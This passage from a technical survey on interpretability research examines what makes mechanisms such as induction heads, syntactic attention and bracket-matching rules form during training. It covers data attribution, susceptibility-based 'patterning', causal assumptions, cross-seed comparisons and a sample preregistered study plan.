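| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention prevented the abrupt rise in grammatical ability and lowered the final BLiMP score. The suppressed model still kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that some abilities depend on syntactic attention, but that the model eventually develops other ways to achieve part of the same result. Increasing syntactic attention did not improve grammatical ability and made the model much worse at predicting words.

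The penalty may also have affected more than syntactic attention. Grammatically related words are often close together, so a model penalised for attending to them also loses much of its access to nearby words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compare the suppressed model to one that ignores word order. Some of the lost grammatical ability may therefore come from losing local context. Penalising attention to equally close words with no grammatical connection would show how much of the loss this explains.

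The suppressed models' loss dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps, well before syntactic attention normally appears, which suggests that they learned a competing strategy. When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention arrived earlier than usual and rose more sharply. When they waited until after the competing strategy had formed, the sharp rise never came. Lifting the penalty while the competing strategy was forming produced the worst models. The norm experiments on grokking also showed that brief and sustained changes can have very different effects.

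The benefit of brief suppression is less certain than the other findings. Suppression improved loss by 0.02, but the improvement was no longer significant in longer runs. The researchers had also chosen to suppress for 3,000 steps because that duration gave the lowest test loss of those they tried.

Experiments that act directly on a mechanism, as when Singh and colleagues clamped parts of an induction circuit, can show what the mechanism contributes while the model is learning. But to find out which property of the text or the objective made the mechanism form, one has to change the training data.

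### Removing and repeating examples

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the individual training samples that contribute most to a particular head. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one sample were given slightly more weight in training.

Suppose the weights $\theta$ are at a minimum of the loss $L$, and example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum the total gradient is again zero:

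$$\nabla L + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_z = 0$$

Close to the old minimum, $\nabla L$ is approximately $H\,d\theta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The weights therefore move by $d\theta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla \ell_z$. If $f$ is a score for the mechanism, it changes in proportion to

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla \ell_z^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla f.$$

Ordinary influence functions use the loss on a test example as $f$ and include all the weights. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the test loss with a measure of what the head does, and included only the head's weights. They approximated $H$ because it is too large to calculate exactly. The formula also assumes that the model is at a minimum, which isn't true in the middle of training. It is therefore best treated as a way to rank samples, and the causal evidence comes from retraining.

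Researchers retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, keeping the original seeds and data order, and changed the training only around the time the heads form. In one set of runs, they ignored the gradients from the highest-ranked samples, which made up at most 10% of the total. In another, they inserted extra copies of those samples. For comparison, they removed or repeated the same number of random samples.

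Removing the high-ranked samples suppressed or delayed both induction heads and previous-token heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples made almost no difference. These controls matter because any deletion reduces the amount of training data, and any repetition changes its order and balance.

The heads ended up with similar scores under either intervention. This supports the claim that the high-ranked samples affect when the heads form but, at these doses, don't determine whether they form. That is narrower than Chen, Luo and Pan's claim that the samples are necessary. Induction scores rose even when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples in the window.

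The high-ranked samples were full of repetition and included XML, LaTeX, computer code, database records and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". They occurred evenly throughout training, so the sudden rise in induction scores did not follow a sudden increase in such text. Samples from earlier or later in training also worked when moved into the window. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected other induction heads, far more than they affected unrelated heads.

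To test whether the repetitive structure was responsible, rather than something else about these documents, they had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 high-ranked samples and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16% at the end of the training window. Patterns taken from the 14-million-parameter model worked better on the 160-million-parameter model than patterns taken from the larger model itself (0.558 against 0.521, compared with 0.508 without added text). This is useful evidence about the training pressure because the new text kept the structure but changed the content. It also fits Aoyama and colleagues' results on repetition.

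Chen, Luo and Pan also claim that induction heads cause in-context learning. When they sped up or slowed down the formation of these heads, in-context learning changed in the same direction. But the samples could affect in-context learning by another route. Repetitive text gives a model practice at using context in general, so removing it might weaken several context-using mechanisms at once. They acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible. To test this, one could repeat the samples while preventing induction heads from forming, and see whether in-context learning still improves.

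The formula covers only a sample's direct effect on the chosen head. A sample may also help an induction head indirectly, by strengthening the previous-token head that supplies its input, so a sample with a low influence score may still be important. Retraining measures the direct and indirect effects together.

### From susceptibilities to a change in the data

Patterning starts from the desired mechanism and works backwards to the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. The method depends on susceptibilities, which measure how part of the model would respond to a small shift in that data.

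As with the local learning coefficient, the calculation varies the weights randomly around their trained values. Apart from a prior, the probability of weights $w$ is proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, where $n\beta$ controls how far they vary. For a head $C$, let $\phi_C(w)$ be the increase in loss when only that head's weights change. The average of $\phi_C$ over this distribution describes how tightly the loss constrains the head.

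Now let a fraction $h$ of the data consist of one particular token $y$ in context $x$. The loss $L$ becomes $L + h(\ell_{xy} - L)$, where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. Differentiating the average of $\phi_C$ with respect to $h$ gives $-n\beta$ times a covariance. Dropping the constant leaves the susceptibility:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

If the parameter settings that raise $\phi_C$ also tend to raise the loss on this token, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Giving the token more weight in the loss makes those settings less likely, so the average of $\phi_C$ falls. Wang and Murfet can estimate the susceptibility from the original model without retraining.

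Putting the susceptibilities in a matrix, with a row for each head and a column for each token, gives the approximate effect of any small change in the data:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

Here $dh$ lists the changes in the tokens' weights and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the heads' averages. Patterning means choosing $d\mu$ and solving for $dh$. Because there are many more tokens than heads, this has many solutions, and Wang and Murfet take the smallest.

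Any candidate can be written as $dh = \chi^{\top}\nu + r$, where $\chi r = 0$. The second part has no effect on the heads and only makes the change in the data larger, so the smallest solution has $r = 0$. Substituting gives $\chi\chi^{\top}\nu = d\mu$, and if the rows of $\chi$ are independent,

$$dh = \chi^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}d\mu = \chi^{\dagger}d\mu.$$

The matrix $\chi^{\dagger}$ is called the pseudoinverse. Suppose one head has susceptibilities of 3 and 1 to two kinds of text. To raise the head's average by 1, the formula changes their weights by 0.3 and 0.1, with the larger change going to the text that has more effect. Together, these changes raise the average by $3 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.1 = 1$.

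A singular value decomposition splits $\chi$ into pairs, each of which links a pattern across tokens, $v$, to a pattern across heads, $u$, with strength $\sigma$. Reweighting the tokens along $v/\sigma$ moves the heads along $u$. When $\sigma$ is small, this requires a large change in the data, and if no token pattern is linked to the desired change, no reweighting can produce it.

### Moving the induction circuit

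Wang and Murfet first applied the method to the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Earlier work on this model found that the second-strongest pair of patterns connects repeated token pairs in the text with the induction circuit, so the formula here reduces to reweighting the tokens that complete a repeated pair.

They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier than with 1 and ended with higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained with a multiplier of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with 4 often had three.

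Reweighting the data clearly affected the mechanism in both directions, but this is weaker evidence for the susceptibility method. Removing the loss on tokens that an induction head predicts well removes most of the reason to form one, so researchers would expect the same result without calculating susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet compared their reweighting with normal training, but not with random reweighting or a simple rule that picks out repeated pairs. Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, although they expect methods that need less computation to work.

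Setting the multiplier to 0 also had side effects. The model's susceptibilities to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words changed, and its loss on ordinary text was the highest of the four settings.

Chen, Luo and Pan only delayed induction heads by removing samples, whereas Wang and Murfet nearly prevented them from forming. The size of the intervention probably explains the difference. Chen, Luo and Pan removed at most 10% of the samples for part of training, which left plenty of repetition elsewhere. Wang and Murfet used a multiplier of 0, which removed the strongest examples of repetition throughout training.

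### Two rules for brackets

The second patterning experiment is a harder test, because the aim was to choose between two mechanisms. It uses a task from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which a transformer reads a sequence of brackets and answers true or false. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$, the two possible rules are:

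- Equal-Count: the totals are the same, so $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Nested: the totals are the same and no bracket closes before it has opened, so $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$ as well.

The sequence `(())` satisfies both rules, `(()` satisfies neither, and `())(` satisfies only Equal-Count. Li and colleagues left all sequences that satisfy only Equal-Count out of the training data, so a network could get every training example right with either rule. They then used the omitted sequences to find out which rule it had learned. A network that follows Nested rejects them all, and one that follows Equal-Count accepts them all.

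They trained 270 networks with different depths, numbers of heads, strengths of weight decay and seeds. Most networks clearly followed one rule or the other. One-layer networks never learned Nested, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay made Equal-Count more common in networks with one or three layers but Nested more common in those with two. Weight decay therefore doesn't favour either rule in general, because the penalty it puts on a rule depends on the network that implements it.

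Some networks instead classified the omitted sequences by their first bracket alone. This shortcut gets half of the false training examples wrong, so the networks can't have relied on it for ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues think it is a remnant of an earlier stage of training. Consistent with this, many one-layer networks seemed to pass through a stage of using it, and it survived only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay.

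Wang and Murfet tried to control which rule a network learns. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. They wanted to add examples that raise one solution's coefficient relative to the other's. With $\chi^{N}$ and $\chi^{EQ}$ as the susceptibilities at the Nested and Equal-Count solutions, and if the two are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudoinverse formula for promoting Nested becomes

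$$dh \propto \chi^{EQ} - \chi^{N}.$$

They measured this gap for 1,024 training sequences, using three networks that had learned each rule. The sequences at one extreme were almost nested, with two extra closing brackets at the end. Among those at the other extreme were false sequences whose totals differed by two and which had more closing than opening brackets for much of their length. Wang and Murfet call these "almost equal". They generated more of each kind, substituted them for ordinary false examples, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

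| Training data | Average share of omitted sequences rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Adding "almost nested" sequences moved every network to the Equal-Count rule, and adding "almost equal" sequences made the Nested rule more common. Both changes were in the predicted direction, even though both rules already gave the right answer on every added example. Both datasets contained repeated copies of the added sequences, so repetition alone can't explain why the results moved in opposite directions.

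How the data changed the outcome is less certain. The "almost nested" data raised the coefficient at the Nested solutions and hardly changed it at the Equal-Count ones, as intended. The "almost equal" data should have raised the coefficient at the Equal-Count solutions, but lowered it at both, and by more at the Nested ones. The gap between the solutions still changed in the intended direction, but because the Nested solutions became simpler rather than because the Equal-Count ones became more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that their change to the data was too large for a formula that assumes tiny changes. By the interventionist standard, changing the data caused the change in rule, but only the "almost nested" result supports the proposed explanation of how.

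The added examples may also have affected the mechanism by changing how fast networks learn Nested. In an "almost nested" sequence, the nesting rule fails only at the last two positions, so the evidence for the rule is easy to miss. In an "almost equal" sequence, the nesting rule often fails at many positions. An experiment could test this explanation by slowing the learning of one rule while keeping the data the same, much as Gibson and colleagues did with Markov chains.

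### When other parts compensate

Li and colleagues also found that the effect of disabling a mechanism can depend on the input. They looked for heads whose attention tracked whether the brackets were correctly nested. Networks with such heads usually followed the Nested rule. The researchers then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens.

Accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on ordinary inputs, but the effects were much larger on the omitted sequences. Testing only ordinary inputs would therefore have understated how much the attention patterns mattered. On the omitted sequences, networks became worse at applying Nested if their heads always attended to nesting errors, but better if their heads attended to errors only when the sequence also ended in error. In the networks that improved, attention had been interfering slightly with the rule that it predicted.

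Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that failing to find an effect is weak evidence that a mechanism is unimportant. They also found that weight decay made the interfering heads more common, which is evidence against the heads being vestigial. The heads may instead be a side effect of learning Nested, or may work properly only on the training distribution.

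Compensation may be an even bigger problem for interventions during training, because the weights can keep adapting. The BERT model with suppressed syntactic attention could develop substitutes over 100,000 steps. Its remaining grammatical ability therefore shows what the model can do without syntactic attention, not how much a normal model relies on it. Measuring the effect soon after the intervention, as well as at the end of training, would help distinguish this reliance from later compensation.

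### What an attribution holds fixed

The question of which training examples caused a mechanism can mean two things. Biderman and colleagues point out that some attribution methods estimate what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while others estimate how much each example affected one particular finished model. The answers can differ because examples seen late in training tend to have more influence. A passage seen in the last few steps may have strongly affected the actual model but matter little on average across reshuffled runs, where it could appear at any point. Biderman and colleagues find that researchers often confuse the two questions.

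Chen, Luo and Pan kept the original run's seed and data order and changed samples within one period, so their results apply to those runs. But samples from other periods also worked, which suggests that a sample's timing matters little for induction heads, at least between about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Wang and Murfet changed the weight of a kind of text from the start and trained with several seeds, so their results show what such a distribution tends to produce.

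The result also depends on how much data is removed at once. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 equally repetitive documents, and an induction head will form within the training run if the model sees at least 200 of them. Removing any one document would not stop the head from forming, so testing documents one at a time would reveal no cause. Removing 900 would stop it. The cause is the total amount of repetition in the corpus, not any single document.

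## What this research has to commit to

Researchers can test a claim about why a mechanism formed only if they have decided what would count as the same mechanism in another network and which result would prove the claim wrong. Both decisions are easy to put off until the results are in.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues object to training a model, finding a fault and then patching the finished product, a habit they call "fix it in post". When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's bias remained. They see a similar limit in research on finished models, which can explain why a model gave a particular answer, but only for one set of weights. An account of the training process could apply to every model it produces.

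They measure progress towards such an account by three abilities, each of which depends on the ones before it:

- Predicting training means forecasting a property of the model before the run ends, and ideally before it begins.
- Intervening on training means noticing that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it while it is still under way.
- Designing training means choosing the desired properties first and then building a procedure that reliably produces them.

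The timing law for induction heads is an attempt at prediction. The patterning experiment with brackets comes closer to design.

Biderman and colleagues consider these abilities necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They take their standards from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who wanted theories to be accurate and consistent, and also to explain things they were not built to explain. A theory that predicts nothing and guides no intervention would hardly be a theory. But someone could forecast accurately by fitting a curve, or find a reliable training recipe by trying thousands of configurations, without knowing why either works.

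### Which level of description is stable

A prediction about a mechanism should concern something that recurs. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for such features in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They followed circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they fed every other connection activations from a misleading input.

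The task they studied most closely was completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, induction heads help detect that "John" has occurred twice. Another group of heads passes this information to "name-mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it. "Copy-suppression" heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

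Individual heads changed roles during training, but the steps of the algorithm remained. One head in this model began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as Thursday to Friday, faded late in training just as another took over. For each step, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of disabling the expected heads with the effect of disabling everything that could have influenced that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70%. Neither figure changed dramatically when heads swapped roles.

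The larger models used the same algorithm, with small differences. For example, their circuits used heads that detect duplicate tokens, which the 160-million-parameter circuit did not. However, the researchers began measuring only once every type of head was present, so the result shows that the algorithm persisted after it formed but doesn't rule out a different one earlier. They also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

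Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar numbers of tokens. Induction heads, for instance, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. This agrees with the timing law, which has no term for model size. But all Pythia models share a batch size and training data, so the number of tokens may differ for other models.

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite so that researchers could compare ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

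In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used nine of these seeds at 14 million parameters to study how models distinguish the senses of a word. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the adjective shows whether the lamb is food or an animal, so a head that attends from the noun to the adjective can help. In every seed, attention to the adjective rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that ended up attending most strongly to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

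Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so one seed could have formed the head almost twice as late as another without anyone being able to tell. The agreement on timing therefore supports a forecast only to within a factor of two.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different models might correspond. Trott tested two of them, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Part of that agreement is expected, since the score starts low and ends high in every model. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier and rose more steeply. The heads' positions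 varied much more than their timing.

| Kind of correspondence | What has to match | Evidence from Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the component does | Similar across sizes on simple tasks |
| Developmental | When it forms | Similar across seeds and sizes, as far as the checkpoints can show |
| Positional | Its layer or relative depth | Varies between seeds |
| Relational | Which other components it works with | Mostly the same across sizes in the John-and-Mary circuit |
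| Configurational | Its region of weight space | Not tested in these studies |

For simple mechanisms, researchers can reasonably predict the function, the types of components and how they connect, and roughly when the mechanism will form, but not which head will perform the function or whether the same head will still perform it at the end of training.

### When to predict a distribution

A prediction of where a head will form should give the probability of each layer across many training runs. For the 14-million-parameter models, a good prediction would be "layer 3 or layer 4, with about equal probability", since predicting only layer 3 would fail about half the time. Predicting the average, layer 3.5, would always fail because there is no such layer.

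Whether a mechanism forms near a threshold also depends on chance, as Nguyen and Reddy's runs showed. Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that seeds near a threshold fall into separate clusters, which can differ in their internal mechanisms. The bracket networks split this way between two rules, so their average score would describe a network that hardly ever occurs.

If a mechanism forms in all nine seeds tested, it could still fail to form in up to 28% of all seeds, at the usual 95% confidence level. Estimating how often a mechanism forms to within ten percentage points takes about 100 seeds when the true rate is near one half. A few seeds can therefore test a claim that a mechanism nearly always forms, but not a claim that it forms 60% of the time rather than 40%.

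When researchers choose what to average over, they also choose which differences need explaining. As Biderman and colleagues observe, pooling results across seeds means treating differences between seeds as noise. This is sensible for predicting when a mechanism usually forms, but it would be a mistake when trying to explain why one seed learned a harmful rule and another did not.

### Controls

Some interpretability methods find convincing structure in untrained networks. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which these tools gave plausible interpretations of randomly initialised networks. They cite the same result for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most. The structure may come from the input data or from the researcher's willingness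 to see a pattern. A study of when mechanisms form can guard against this by running the same test on the untrained network. If that network passes, the test can't show when training produced a mechanism.

A placebo component serves a similar purpose when researchers disable part of a network, because removing almost any head does some damage. Rivière and Trott disabled heads they suspected of helping with word senses and, for comparison, other heads in the same layer. They measured how well the model's representations predicted people's judgements of whether two uses of a word were related. In the 14-million-parameter model, disabling the suspected heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the original performance than disabling the others. In the 410-million-parameter model, the difference was tiny, and it disappeared in the layer that performed best. Without the placebo, any drop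 in the larger model would have looked like evidence that the suspected heads mattered. A stricter placebo would also match the heads on their overall contribution to the model, since a very active head may be important for almost everything.

Rivière and Trott also changed the test sentences and found that one of their two main heads did something simpler than they had supposed. When they wrote "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mostly to "of", the word just before the noun. It was largely a previous-token head, which had attended to adjectives because they came just before the noun. The other head still attended to the adjective.

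Held-out runs are a good test of a forecast only if they differ from the runs used to fit it, so holding out the largest batch size or a whole family of models is better than holding out a random fifth of the runs.

Finally, researchers can write down the prediction before the run. Biderman and colleagues describe how the Pythia developers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. Their first experiments found that order made no difference, but later work with better methods supported the prediction. Biderman and colleagues present this as science working well, and it may be, but researchers who improve their methods only after an unwelcome result can eventually find support for almost any hypothesis. This is harder to do if they state beforehand which result would count as a failure, and report that failure even if a later experiment succeeds.

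### Stating the assumptions

Even a well-controlled experiment supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Suppose someone raises the weight decay, sees grokking happen sooner, and concludes that pressure toward a smaller parameter norm drives grokking. That conclusion assumes that weight decay acts only through this pressure, but weight decay also changes the effective learning rate, as the debate over grokking showed.

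Joshi and colleagues offer vocabulary for making such assumptions explicit. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in formation time when the share of repeated text doubles. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers. An equivalence class is a set of explanations we cannot tell apart with the available evidence. For example, changing only weight decay leaves "smaller weights" and "larger relative updates" in the same equivalence class.

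Their example is two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them will not show which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. Similarly, two theories of formation that make the same predictions for every ordinary training run may make different predictions once someone reduces the gradient to one circuit.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that the field rarely states these assumptions. They report that none of the 30 papers they audited had a section on identification assumptions. Depending on how strictly they counted, 19 to 26 of the papers instead offered a validation measure, such as the effect of disabling a circuit. That effect doesn't rule out other routes through the network.

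The audit is weaker evidence than these numbers make it seem. Its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and other basic details, so they would almost certainly have missed a separate section on assumptions. They also agreed only modestly on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. A smaller audit of the main text of ten papers found no such section either, though six papers discussed some assumptions. But that audit had only one coder, and its sample was not random. The evidence shows that the problem occurs in prominent work, but not how common it is.

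Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. They also want authors to number their assumptions in the main text, give a test or a possible refutation for each important one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. They acknowledge that these statements could become boilerplate. Asking for a possible refutation is probably the best protection against that, because it is hard to name a specific result that would count against a vague assumption.

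### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Researchers also disagree about what kind of explanation they are looking for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: they concern the network itself, not a larger system built around it.
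- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, not merely to useful fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: they trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show them to be wrong.

Researchers want an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations at each stage as well as its outputs, because two different algorithms can give the same outputs. This assumes that a trained network contains a definite explanation of its own behaviour that they can extract.

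By this definition, some of the best-known theories of formation are not mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that Varma and colleagues' work on circuit efficiency could fail the ontic condition because it relies on a hypothesised efficiency measure. The definition also excludes explanations by general law, which would seem to rule out the free energy formula and the timing law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that such work is useless.

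How to classify efficiency is debatable. A network's weight norm and logit size are both measurable, but when two circuits share weights, it is less clear how much of the norm belongs to each. If there is no principled way to divide it, efficiency may be partly a bookkeeping device. Even so, the theory predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it, so a theory can fail the ontic condition and still make a successful risky prediction.

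Joshi and colleagues argue instead that evidence identifies what researchers can recover through a given set of interactions with a network, not which entities exist. Several descriptions may fit all the results of those interactions, and there may be no basis for singling one out as the true explanation. This more modest position is enough for predicting formation, because two laboratories can disagree about whether an induction head is ultimately real as long as they apply the same test and get the same answer about when one appeared.

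The positions are closer on precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it, and that interpreting a network always requires choosing a level of detail. The results on swapping heads show why this choice matters. A description of the John-and-Mary circuit that specifies individual heads would be out of date within the same training run, while one that specifies only types of heads would remain accurate.

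### Objections

One objection is that this research requires too many training runs. Most models come with neither multiple seeds nor early checkpoints, and training more is expensive. Trott replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to study, and that researchers can use Pythia and OLMo 2 in the meantime. Some studies also don't need both resources. For example, comparing where heads end up requires several seeds but no checkpoints.

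Studying mechanisms that form early can also take less compute. The 14-million-parameter Pythia model had nearly reached its final performance on word senses by step 2,000 of 143,000. If new runs kept the original learning-rate schedule but stopped at step 4,000, researchers could train about 35 seeds with the compute needed for one complete run. These shorter runs could show when a mechanism forms, but not whether it lasts after step 4,000.

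**Closed frontier training.** Small open models may not behave like the largest ones, whose training outsiders can't observe. Trott acknowledges that researchers lack a representative sample of models and thinks getting one will probably require institutions to coordinate. Pythia is one model family with one set of training data. A developer could help without releasing its weights by recording a forecast before training and letting an outside auditor check it against the checkpoints. Without this kind of evidence, claims about how mechanisms form in frontier models are extrapolations from smaller open ones.

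**Tools can be useful without a theory of how mechanisms form.** A probe can detect a dangerous request, and a steering vector (a direction added to a network's activations) can make a model refuse one. Supporters of "pragmatic interpretability" would judge tools by measurable success at such tasks. Biderman and colleagues accept that engineering has worked and that urgent safety problems need quick fixes, but they argue that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next, and that nobody can anticipate the failures without a predictive theory. Joshi and colleagues add examples of methods that worked in testing and then failed on different inputs.

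The objection is a good one for someone who has to monitor an existing model, but not for someone deciding how to train the next one, because there is no model to probe yet. Better automated tools could describe each new model quickly, but only after training.

### A study plan for a hypothetical mechanism

Suppose a researcher suspects that language models form a "heading head". When the model predicts a table cell, this head attends to the heading of that cell's column. If the heading is "Year", for example, the head makes a number more likely. The researcher claims that the head forms because headings are informative, and that it forms later when informative headings are rarer.

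The product equation gives a numerical prediction. If informative tables make up a share $c$ of the training text, they supply a share $c$ of the average gradient. The growth of the mechanism then follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2c\,u\,(s-u).$$

The share $c$ changes only the speed, so cutting it to a quarter should make formation take four times as long.

In every run, tables make up 4% of the text. The researcher varies how many of the tables have informative headings and gives the rest generic labels such as "Column 1".

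| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Network | 70 million parameters, 131,000 tokens per update, 16,600 updates |
| Share of text in tables with informative headings | 0%, 1%, 2% or 4% |
| Seeds | 12 for each share, varying both initial weights and data order |
| Extra runs | 12 at the 4% share, with the loss on informative tables multiplied by a quarter |
| Checkpoints | The untrained network, then 45 more from update 250, each about 10% later than the last |
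| Score | Attention to the correct heading minus average attention to the others, on new tables |
| Formation | The first checkpoint where a head scores above 0.3 and above every head in the untrained networks |
| Placebo | Another head in the same layer whose output is about as large |

The researcher does the 4% runs first. If the head forms after 2,000 updates on average, the researcher publishes forecasts of 4,000 updates for the 2% runs and 8,000 for the 1% runs before starting either. The runs last twice as long as the longest forecast, so that a head that forms late isn't mistaken for one that never forms.

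Formation times in Aoyama and colleagues' small models varied by up to 16% between seeds. With that much variation, 12 seeds at each share would measure the ratio between the 1% and 4% runs to within about 14%, at 95% confidence. The researcher commits to these refutations:

- The timing prediction fails if the whole confidence interval for that ratio lies outside 3 to 5.3. A measured ratio of 2, for instance, would refute it.
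- The claim that informative headings are necessary fails if the head forms in two or more of the 12 runs without them. This could happen if models use headings to keep track of which column comes next.
- The claim about the head's function fails if disabling it harms the prediction of table cells no more than disabling the placebo.

Tables with informative headings might speed up formation because they contribute more gradient or because they provide more varied examples. The main comparison can't distinguish these explanations, but the extra runs can. If only the gradient matters, the head should form at about the same time in the extra runs as in the 1% runs. If variety matters too, it should form sooner in the extra runs.

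The forecast mainly assumes that the optimiser preserves the effect of the smaller share. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales gradients and might partly cancel that effect. The researcher states this assumption in advance. If the ratio turns out to be 2, the forecast will have failed, though Adam's rescaling will be a reasonable explanation to test in the next study.

All 60 runs together would take about 1/400 of the computation needed to train the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, based on the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.
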